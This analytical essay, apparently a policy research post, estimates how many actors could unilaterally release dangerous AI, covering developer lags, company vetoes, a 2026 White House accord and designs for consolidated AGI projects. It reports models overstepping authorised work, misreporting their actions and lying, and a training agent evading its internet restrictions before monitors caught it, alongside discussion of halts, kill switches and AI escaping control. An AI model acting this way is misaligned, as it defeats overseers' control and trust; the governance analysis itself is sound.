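The list of frontier developers depends on the test. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models do tasks from 44 occupations and judges compare the results without knowing which model produced them. In late November, the best models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot scored 1866, 1857 and 1856, which is effectively a tie because the margins of error are about 26 points. No OpenAI model was in the top 15. If office work were what mattered, Meta and Moonshot would belong at the frontier.

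| Distance from the frontier | Developers |
|---|---|
| At the frontier | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Within about four months | Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |
| Within about a year | MiniMax, Xiaomi |
| Unclear | Mistral, Baidu, Thinking Machines and other new laboratories |

Distance here means lag, the time since a competitor first released a model at least as good. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and it scored 54. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 76 days earlier, scored 55 on the June version of the index. On the occupational tasks, Alibaba's November model trailed by about two months and DeepSeek's October model by about one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated a lag of 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June.

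The evidence for the third row is older. In June, MiniMax's best model scored a point above Kimi K2.6, which was about five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro was near that level in April. Mistral is harder to place. Its Large 4 model scored 26.0 on version 5 in early November, according to Raschka (2026), while OpenAI's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scores 57.

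Scores from different versions of the index can't go in one list. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July and 47 in September, after Artificial Analysis changed the tests, according to results reproduced in the newsletter The Code.

### How far behind the open-weight developers are

Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published the weights of recent models. These developers matter to the count because published weights can't be recalled. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index.

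Some models have come much closer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on 16 July, 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. But the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results from public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside hosting companies that serve open models badly.

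The lag also varies by capability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. If the danger is models helping people break into computers, a four-month limit would exclude the open-weight models and leave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and perhaps Meta and xAI.

A lag measures how long ago the frontier was at a developer's current level, and catching up can take longer than that. Moonshot's score on Epoch's index rose 3.4 points in the 83 days between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. At that rate, closing an 8-point gap would take more than six months, even if the frontier did not advance.

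One developer's release can also help another catch up. On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training K3 on Fable 5's outputs. The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot had a model to release sooner because Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public. The number of developers who could release such a model would then depend partly on whether anyone had already released one.

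### Who decides inside each company

The count so far treats each company as one actor, which overcounts if a release needs several people's approval. If all nine developers in the first two rows required two independent approvals, the chance of at least one mistaken release would fall from 78.9% to 20.5%.

The companies' published safety frameworks give only part of the answer. These entries come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), the 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies often revise these documents, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so each entry describes the edition named.

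| Company | Who approves a release | Who can stop it | What the framework leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group | The board, including through its Safety and Security Committee | How quickly the board must hear about a disputed release |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Either of them, if both must agree | What happens if the two disagree |
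| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, for models that reach a danger threshold | The same body | Its members and voting rules |
| Meta | A leadership team | The same team | Its members, and whether one of them can overrule the rest |
| xAI | No named person or body | No named person or body | Whose approval a release needs |

OpenAI's internal safety group can only advise, so it can't veto a release. The chief executive's approval is enough unless the board acts in time. The board's committee can halt a release without replacing the chief executive, but someone has to tell it about a problem before the release.

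At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no shares in the company can appoint most of the board. This gives the trust power over who runs the company, but not a separate vote on each model. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

Meta's and xAI's leaders face weaker checks from above. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him. Musk has similar control over xAI. Without evidence that others would refuse to carry out a release, the safest assumption is that one person at each company can order it.

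### The releases and pauses of 2026

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model sometimes went beyond the work users had authorised and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less prone to give up on difficult tasks (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had to choose between this persistence and keeping the model within limits.

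The decision had a commercial cost. It came just before OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. So OpenAI can hold back a planned release even when a competitor gains from the delay.

It is harder to tell who had the veto. Altman had called for slower AI development earlier that month, so he may have agreed with the safety staff. Testing their independence would require a case where they wanted to stop a model and he didn't.

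GPT-6.1 stayed shelved, but OpenAI planned to train the same base model further for later versions. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. If the extra training fixed the problems, the veto worked as it should. But a veto can fail if the company keeps presenting slightly different models until one passes.

OpenAI also paused some work before any question of release arose. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had added precautions. A company could be good at pausing this kind of work but bad at holding back a release, or the reverse.

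Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Its new policy dropped that pledge. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

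These exceptions make one company's release more likely to lead to another's. This hardly matters if a second release adds no harm. If each company's system carries a separate risk, as in the urn argument, the most optimistic developer adds to the danger through both its own model and the models that others release in response.

### The dispute over pace

In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower AI development. Musk and several other lab heads also supported slowing down, according to Asianet Newsable. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

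If a slowdown works only when every leading developer joins, the least worried one can prevent it. The others could slow down anyway, but they would fall behind the one that didn't. Zuckerberg's view therefore had more effect on the outcome than Amodei's or Altman's, even though other companies supported the two of them. Rejecting an industry-wide slowdown doesn't mean he would release a particular model he knew to be dangerous.

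The pure unilateralist's curse comes only from disagreement about the facts, but here the companies also had different interests. According to The Code, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on the Artificial Analysis index in early September at 53, and Meta's best model scored 48. A slowdown that preserved those positions would have suited Anthropic and OpenAI better than it suited Meta. Musk's support for a slowdown fits this explanation less well, because xAI was behind too.

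The companies' behaviour afterwards also points to competition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. We'd expect these releases from companies that would prefer a slower race but don't want to lose the current one. The companies may also have judged each model safe, and calling for everyone to slow down didn't commit them to slowing down alone.

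Disagreements about facts and conflicting interests have different solutions. If Zuckerberg and Amodei disagreed only about the facts, sharing test results could help them agree. If Meta would lose money or influence by slowing down, the same evidence might convince Zuckerberg that AI is risky without changing what Meta does. An agreement would then need to compensate Meta for slowing down or penalise it for going ahead.

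### Whether outsiders have a veto

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the president of OpenAI, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

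Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and an auditor who finds a problem can report it but has no stated power to block a release.

The board committee has more potential to gain a veto, because its job includes making sure that the company fixes problems. A board could let it block releases until the problems are fixed. The committee would then have a real veto, but it would still be part of the company and depend on the people who appoint and remove directors.

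None of this was fully in place by early December. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the White House to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord therefore can't explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and it is no reason to lower the count for 2026.

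Some proposals would embed outside evaluators in a company, where they could test a model and speak to staff long before release. They would probably learn more than an auditor who visits occasionally. But they count as a veto point only if the company must delay the release when they object.

Governments have also mostly asked for information. California's law requires reports. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can decline the examination or ignore its result, although officials might persuade it to delay a release.

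Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety verification, Asianet Newsable reported. The request alone doesn't restrict OpenAI, but if the court granted it, the verifier could block OpenAI's releases for as long as the injunction lasted.

Laws elsewhere go further in some respects. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power covers the European market and would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to pass a security assessment before they open certain services to the Chinese public. Officials can therefore block those services, but the assessment is largely about content, and the same developers publish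 weights that people abroad can use.

Even a strict American veto would not cover the four Chinese developers among the nine at the frontier or within about four months of it. The other five signed the accord. If an American regulator prevented every mistaken release by those five, there would still be a 49.9% chance that at least one of the Chinese developers would make one, assuming independent errors and the usual error rate.

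### Three counts

The table treats each developer as one actor with an error rate of 15.9%. The last column uses a correlation of 0.5 between developers' errors.

| Count | Who is included | Main assumption | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 3 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Only the very best models are dangerous, and only releases in the next few weeks matter | 40.4% | 32.2% |
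| Middle: 9 | Also Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | A release would do as much harm four months from now, and public tests measure the lag correctly | 78.9% | 52.1% |
| High: 15 | Also MiniMax, Xiaomi and four others, such as Mistral or a new laboratory | A release would do as much harm a year from now, and nobody finds a defence in the meantime | 92.5% | 60.8% |

The high count includes four extra developers as an allowance rather than a forecast about particular companies. The middle count is the most sensitive to the evidence on open-weight models. If these models' true lag is nearly twice that estimated from public tests, the four Chinese developers miss the four-month limit and the count falls to five. The risk is then 57.8% if errors are independent and 41.4% if they are correlated.

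## Count the decision points inside a consolidated project

The United States has no consolidated project yet. In October 2026, President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). AI companies still make their own decisions, so we have to count a merged project's decision points from published designs. Two designs are detailed enough for this: Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a US government project and Forethought's plan for an international one.

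### Who can stop, advance and restart a US project

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, stopping a training run is much easier than continuing one. The President or any member of the technical staff can call for an immediate halt. Senior staff take turns serving as the contact person, who carries out the halt.

A model also needs the Board's approval at several checkpoints. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four: before the main training, after it, before anyone uses the model internally, and before the model gets new tools, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team presents a safety case (a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe), and a supermajority of the Board has to accept it.

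| Decision | Who can start it | Whose refusal defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | Any technical employee, or the President | The contact person |
| Longer halt | Increasingly senior staff, and finally the Board | Whoever has to approve the extension |
| Moving to the next stage | A technical team with a safety case | Enough Board members to prevent a supermajority |
| Restarting after a halt | A technical team with a safety case | Enough Board members to prevent a supermajority |

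Hundreds of people may be able to initiate a halt, but nobody can advance or restart a model alone through the official process, because both steps require a team's proposal and the Board's votes.

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't fix the size of the Board or define the supermajority. One of the bodies she models it on, the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities, has up to five members. Suppose approval takes four votes out of five, and the members make independent errors at the usual rate of 15.9%. The Board then passes a harmful step 0.3% of the time and blocks a good one 18.1% of the time. Correlated errors would raise the first figure. A good AI model has to get through four checkpoints, and if the members judged it afresh at each one, they would wrongly block it at least once 55.0% of the time.

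Publishing the weights isn't one of the four checkpoints. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to limit the Board to technical safety and leave strategic decisions to the rest of the government, so her design doesn't specify who could order the release of the weights.

The rules for restarting are also ambiguous. Resuming training requires a safety case and a supermajority, but the Board has the final say only on concerns that nobody has resolved at a lower level. If a manager could declare a concern resolved and restart the run, that manager would be a release point. The default when the Board can't agree also affects the risk. A dangerous run resumes by mistake 0.3% of the time if it stays stopped until four members vote to restart it, compared with 3.1% if it resumes unless three members vote to keep it stopped.

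Wrongful halts would be common but short. With 300 technical staff, each with a 0.1% chance of wrongly calling a halt in a given month, the project would have at least one unnecessary halt in 25.9% of months. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the rule to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cable to stop production. She acknowledges that someone could sabotage the project by faking safety concerns, but thinks requiring senior approval for halts longer than an hour would reduce that risk.

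### The contact person can defeat a halt

Hastings-Woodhouse wants only one intermediary so that a halt happens quickly, but every request for an official halt then goes through that person. If the intermediary wrongly refuses 15.9% of the time, the halt fails 15.9% of the time, even if fifty engineers and the President all ask for it.

The President can't get around this with a remote switch, because the project would disconnect its data centres from outside networks for security. He could dismiss the contact person and appoint another, but this might take too long. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is hard to rule out an AI improving itself beyond human control within hours or even minutes.

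A contact person who only carries out instructions should refuse far less often than someone who judges each request. They could still be ill, asleep or under pressure from a manager who wants the run to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse would bar whoever is on duty from interacting with the model so that it can't manipulate them, but then they can't check an engineer's warning themselves.

Having two contact people on duty, either of whom could carry out a halt, would reduce the failure rate from 15.9% to 2.5%. This might cause a few more unnecessary halts, but they matter little when a halt is easy to reverse.

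Hastings-Woodhouse also offers a more cautious alternative, in which staff submit requests to a compliance or risk team for rapid review. That would make sabotage harder but add another veto point. If the reviewers and the contact person each wrongly refused 15.9% of the time, a dangerous run would continue 29.2% of the time.

Whether the contact person has a veto in practice depends on technical access. Pausing a single run is technically simple, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects most of the delay to come from getting permission. An engineer who can stop the run directly doesn't need the contact person. The project could let engineers keep this ability but prevent them from copying the weights.

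### Whether the President can override the Board

Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to give the Board binding authority. Under her design, the President can order a halt but can't order the project to continue. But we also have to ask who can remove the people with the veto, as with OpenAI's directors in 2023.

On the nuclear model, the President would nominate the Board's members and the Senate would confirm them. Until recently, Congress could also protect members of such bodies from dismissal without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The 6–3 ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

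The ruling covers only that commission. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, notes that dozens of bodies have similar protections and that these now appear to be on "precarious legal footing". The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has kept its independence for now, so Congress might try to copy its arrangements for an AI project, but it is unclear whether the courts would extend the exception.

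The effect on the count depends on how Congress words the voting rule. Suppose three members favour a step and two object. If the law requires four votes, firing the objectors achieves nothing until the Senate confirms a replacement. If it requires two-thirds of the members in office, the three who remain after the firings can approve the step immediately. In the worst case, a President who could dismiss every objector would in effect make the decision alone, and the risk would rise from 0.3% back to 15.9%.

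The nuclear board also allows at most three members from one political party, so the required four votes would have to include at least one member from outside the largest party. But Texas Public Radio reports that the ruling effectively ends a similar requirement at the Federal Trade Commission, so this protection may not last either.

A President might bypass the Board by calling a decision strategic, without firing anyone. Hastings-Woodhouse admits there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy, since fear of falling behind China could affect how much risk people accept.

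### An international project with weighted votes

Forethought's 2026 design divides votes by ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the eight other founding countries would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obey the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to new members. Companies could buy shares but would have no vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which include deploying a model and publishing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty at the end of the same proposal leaves out the founders' condition, and this changes who can block a decision:

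| Decision | Can the US pass it alone? | Can the US block it alone? | Who else can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Major, with the founders' condition | No | Yes | Any four founders, or holders of more than a third of the votes |
| Major, under the draft treaty | Possibly | Yes | Only holders of more than a third of the votes |

"Possibly" is there because companies can't vote. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares could carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5% of those, just over two-thirds. That would be enough if the treaty counts only shares with votes, but not if it counts all shares, and the draft doesn't specify which. Under the draft, the eight other founders could not block a release with their 15% even if they voted together.

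Under the founders' condition, a release needs approval from the United States and at least five of the other eight governments. If each government is one actor with the usual error rate, that condition alone lets through 0.06% of harmful releases and blocks 18.0% of good ones.

The draft's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, although a supermajority must agree on the safety policy that all development follows. A run that complied with the policy would seem to need only an ordinary majority, which the United States has. The United States could therefore decide alone to build a model, at a risk of 15.9% unless another founder used a kill switch, even though nine governments would share control over releasing it.

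The voting system has a precedent in Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite network in the 1960s. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

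A veto that expires would suit reversible decisions, such as starting a training run. It would suit publishing weights less well, because publication can't be undone and the objectors would have only 60 days to change the others' minds.

### Whether a member could leave with the technology

The draft treaty has no clause about leaving, so it matters what a departing member could take. Forethought proposes to encrypt the weights and give each founder one part of the key. *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with fuller notes, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. In this method, the key is the point where a random curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives a different point on the curve. With a curve of the right complexity, any six points are enough to work out the key, while any five are compatible with every possible key.

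This protects stored weights from any single founder. But the model has to use decrypted weights when it runs, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. If the US government seized those data centres while the model was running, it might be able to copy the weights without anybody else's part of the key.

Forethought includes the kill switches to prevent such a seizure but doubts that the United States would accept them. In a milder version, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The other founders could then reduce the project's computing power but could not stop the United States from using its own chips.

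If the United States left, it would also keep the American companies that Forethought expects to do the development, and their engineers would know how to build the next model. A smaller founder that left would take only one part of a key, which is useless by itself. It might still have some power over the others, since several founders supply essential chipmaking equipment.

Contractors add another possible actor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that the chief executive of a private company that built AGI could outwit the board or start ignoring it. If an international project hired such a company, it would have to make sure the company's chief executive couldn't bypass nine governments in the same way.

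### Bypasses can outweigh the approvals

Both designs concentrate on official decisions, but people with access to the weights can avoid those. Suppose that a project requires three independent approvals, which let through a harmful release 0.4% of the time. It also has 20 people who could each publish the weights without permission, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that at least one does is:

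1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2%

The approvals and the bypasses together give a risk of 18.5%. Even perfect approvals would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points.

Now suppose five laboratories each have 20 such people. A merger can leave the number unchanged or reduce it, and so can the separate laboratories:

| Arrangement | People who can bypass the approvals | Chance that at least one wrongly does |
|---|---|---|
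| Five separate laboratories | 100 | 63.4% |
| Merged project, everyone keeps access | 100 | 63.4% |
| Merged project, access cut to 20 people | 20 | 18.2% |
| Five separate laboratories, access cut to four people each | 20 | 18.2% |
| Merged project, access cut to four people | 4 | 3.9% |

For this part of the count, what matters is how many people have access, not whether the laboratories merge.

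A merger makes it possible to cut the number of people with full access further, though the merged project might not do so. If an organisation needs at least four such people to keep its systems running, five laboratories need at least 20 between them, but a single project could manage with four.

### A larger project may have more people to watch

According to Forethought's 2024 note on merging Western developers, a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and might have fewer models to protect. With the same total staff, it would also have one set of software to check instead of several.

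But the total might not stay the same. In a toy example from the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note, the US government merges three laboratories with 100 employees each, then spends so much on beating China that the project grows to 1,000 employees.

Suppose that 5% of employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly publishing them. The three laboratories together have 15 such people, so the risk that at least one of these people does so is 14.0%. The larger project has 50, and its risk is 39.5%. To match the laboratories, it would have to limit access to 1.5% of its staff, or vet people carefully enough to cut each one's chance from 1% to 0.3%.

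Government security experts might achieve both. Intelligence agencies have much more practice than AI companies at restricting secrets to the few people who need them. But the government could impose the same rules on separate companies, as Hadshar and Davidson note. The argument from size is therefore strongest against a rapid merger, in which the project hires quickly and postpones decisions about who needs access.

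### Rival teams inside the project

A merger can also leave old rivalries in place. Hadshar and Davidson expect some racing between teams within a single project, and Forethought's design for an international project allows the project to hire several companies at once. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all became contractors, each would probably want its own model chosen for the next large training run.

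If each of five teams could connect its own model to new tools without asking anyone, the project would have as many unilateral actors for that action as five separate companies. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoint for new permissions would stop all five teams from acting alone, provided they couldn't connect the tools before the Board voted.

Smaller training runs are harder to control. Hastings-Woodhouse expects many to happen at the same time, and wants the Board to concentrate on the largest models. A team that found a better training method could produce a dangerous model while staying below the size that requires a vote. This is partly why she wants staff to report increases in "effective compute", which accounts for better methods as well as more hardware.

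The project's AI systems also belong on the list if they have the necessary access. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the Board to decide how much authority these systems can have and to limit how much they speed up research. If they made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. Without those hours, the rules could still require a checkpoint while an AI agent made most of the decisions between votes.

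### What lowers the count, and what it costs

The first row of this table uses the 20 people with a 1% error rate. The other rows use independent actors with a 15.9% error rate.

| Change | Risk before | Risk after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people must act together to reach the weights | 18.2% | 1.7% | Urgent work waits for a second person |
| Six of nine governments must unlock the weights, instead of one | 15.9% | 0.09% | Nine governments need time to decide, and block a good release 4.1% of the time |
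| An outside body must confirm the Board's decision | 0.3% | 0.04% | The chance of blocking a good step rises from 18.1% to 31.1% |

The two-person figure counts every case in which at least two people go wrong. Those people would also have to find each other, so the true risk could be lower, unless one of them is good at persuading colleagues.

Merging can weaken a two-person rule. Five laboratories with 20 people each have 950 possible pairs, because both people must work at the same laboratory. A merged project in which any two of the 100 can act together has 4,950. Merging therefore raises the risk from 8.2% to 26.4%. The project could avoid this by cutting the number of people with access, or by storing the weights in sections that different teams control.

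Split keys reduce both kinds of mistake because a release needs agreement from only six of the nine governments, so three can wrongly refuse without blocking it. If all nine had to agree, they would block a good release 78.9% of the time. The benefit of splitting the keys depends on the governments judging separately. If eight of them usually followed the United States, it would add little.

Of the three changes, outside consent gives the least benefit for the effort here, because the Board's risk was already low. It may be more useful against a President who replaces the Board, if the outside body belongs to another government. But it can't stop an engineer who already has the weights. A project with 20 such engineers should deal with their access before it adds another approval.

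Strict approvals can also delay the whole project. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would probably mean pausing, which she thinks the project should accept. The delay would matter less if nobody outside the project could catch up.

### Who remains outside

A US government project might be able to stop other American developers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, could give the project control of the necessary computing hardware. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

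A consolidated American project would not stop developers in other countries. Suppose it replaced the five American developers in the earlier count of nine, and all its releases went through a board with the 0.3% risk. The chance of at least one mistaken release would still be 50.0% because of the four Chinese developers. That is about the same as under the strict American veto considered earlier.

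An international project could include more of them. Forethought proposes inviting China to join, though not as a founder. Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval. Non-members that respected the limit would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits and promises not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI. A forum comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* adds that membership would reduce countries' reasons to build frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it.

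A merger could also make outsiders more dangerous. *AGI and World Government* argues that if a project might come to dominate the world, countries outside it could steal its weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. The merger would then leave fewer unilateral actors, but those that remained would have a higher error rate.

Secret projects are the hardest to count. Satellites and records of electricity use might expose a hidden data centre, but Hastings-Woodhouse explains that inspectors inside a known data centre would find no physical trace showing whether it had run a forbidden calculation. Chips that automatically enforce the rules could help. She cites one estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work, while the research organisation RAND expects such chips to take several years to develop and deploy.

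## Weigh what each actor could do and compare the two arrangements

A consolidated project with three required approvals is far less likely than five laboratories to take a harmful action by mistake, but each of its mistakes could do more damage. To compare the two arrangements, we need to know both the probability that someone takes the action and each actor's stake, meaning the harm it could do by taking the action alone.

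### What makes a stake large

How much harm an actor could do alone depends mainly on how far its AI outperforms everyone else's, whether anyone can undo the damage, how soon others notice, and whether they are strong enough to respond.

A merger can greatly raise the stakes of one action and leave those of another almost unchanged. For example, if five companies hold equally capable models, publishing the weights of any one of them does about the same harm, and a merged project that published a similar model would do no more harm.

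Suppose a leader secretly uses a model to influence an election, believing this is good for the country. The head of one of five companies has about a fifth of the computing power and four rivals with similar models, while the head of a merged project has all the computing power and no such rivals.

Suppose each of the four rivals has a 20% chance per month of discovering the interference. The first discovery then comes after 1.7 months on average. If the merged project has only one outside inspector, who is as good as one rival, discovery takes five months on average. If the harm grows in proportion to both time and computing power, the harm from the project is about 15 times as large as the harm from one company, with about a factor of five coming from computing power and a factor of three from the delay. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the interference stops once someone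 discovers it.

The stakes could also be lower than people expect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists the possibility that little happens after someone builds AGI, because competitors soon catch up and the effects on the world are slow to arrive. A merged project would then have less time to use its advantage.

### How a merger concentrates power

In Forethought's 2024 note, Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging Western developers into one project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any developer has now. Fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. With no competitors, it would also have less reason to prove that its AI serves the public rather than its developers.

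People outside the project would probably also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies lose customers unless they sell better products sooner and at lower prices, but a single project could keep its best systems for itself. The gap between the project and everyone else would then grow, even if its models were no better than those separate companies would have built.

Closer ties to government would add to this. Hadshar and Davidson expect AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are, but the President and other officials have limited time and could be much more involved if there were only one project. That project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

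How much a merger adds to the concentration of power depends on what would happen without it. If one company was going to leave the rest behind anyway, power would become concentrated even without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs.

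They also mention an unusual case where a merger would spread power out. Separate American developers might get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, while a slower merged project would let China keep up.

### What could lower the stake

The project could have narrow permissions. In one version, it is allowed to do only pre-training and safety testing, and it must give many private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies adapt the models and compete to sell them, so customers can still choose between suppliers. The project can't charge monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying.

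This plan is weak because the project could break the rules. Competing companies share their technology because they would otherwise lose customers, but a single project would share it only because a policy required it to. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make the project respect its limits once it had enormous power, and say they had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

Similar rules could, without a merger, stop a leading company from pulling away from its rivals. The note suggests that the leader could be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would limit its lead but also give more organisations copies of powerful models that someone could leak.

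A merged project might also work more slowly, which would give others time to notice problems and prepare. In the discussion of Forethought's note, one commenter called this the most important consideration and gave nuclear fusion as an example. In the 1960s there were many projects and people were learning quickly, but progress became very slow after the field centralised around one expensive design. Another commenter replied that progress probably depended on better magnets, materials and electronics, so the difficulty may have caused the centralisation. The Manhattan Project also gives little evidence about whether merging slows work, because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it.

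The two sides also disagree about whether a slowdown would be good. The note treats bureaucracy as a drawback because it could shrink America's lead over China, while the commenter argues that it helps by leaving more time to solve alignment. One of the note's authors called that position reasonable but didn't favour slowing down indiscriminately, because that would also make the safety work less competent.

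Control by several governments could lower any one leader's stake, as the voting rules in the international design are meant to do. But a commenter on Forethought's note worried that a global project would concentrate power even more, and that countries with different ideologies would each try to take it over.

### Why Hadshar and Davidson think merging is probably net bad

Hadshar and Davidson worry that concentrated power could lead to permanent dictatorship through a coup, or to a less varied future in which few people have any influence and humanity explores fewer ways of living. They think the benefits of merging are probably too small to justify these risks.

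Pooling American computing power in a single project might lengthen the United States' lead over China. The country could then slow down when AI becomes most dangerous without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, a pause might be politically difficult however large the lead.

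A merger might also reduce racing between Western companies, though Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could achieve much of this without one. They also expect that some competition would improve safety, because companies want to look responsible, examine each other's systems, and sell products that customers can trust.

Scher was sceptical of that last point. He compared it to consumers' preference for companies with good environmental and social records, which has a small but noticeable effect on what they buy. He also thought that at most 500 people, and possibly no one, could check a technical argument that one company's AI was aligned and another's wasn't. One of the authors replied that customers benefit personally from an aligned AI in a way they don't from a company's good environmental record, and that they could rely on a government institute to check the argument.

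Later in the discussion of Forethought's note, Scher said that events had made him somewhat more pessimistic. He said several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers, including Scher, had switched to them because they were more capable. The note's author agreed but doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, so its decision to shelve the model is weak evidence about pressure from customers.

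Hadshar and Davidson call their conclusion very uncertain and say readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation would fail to restrain the companies, if China would be unable to speed up, or if somebody could design a single project whose limits hold. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do, and say they haven't modelled how that risk trades off against concentrated power.

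### Leaders who want to seize power

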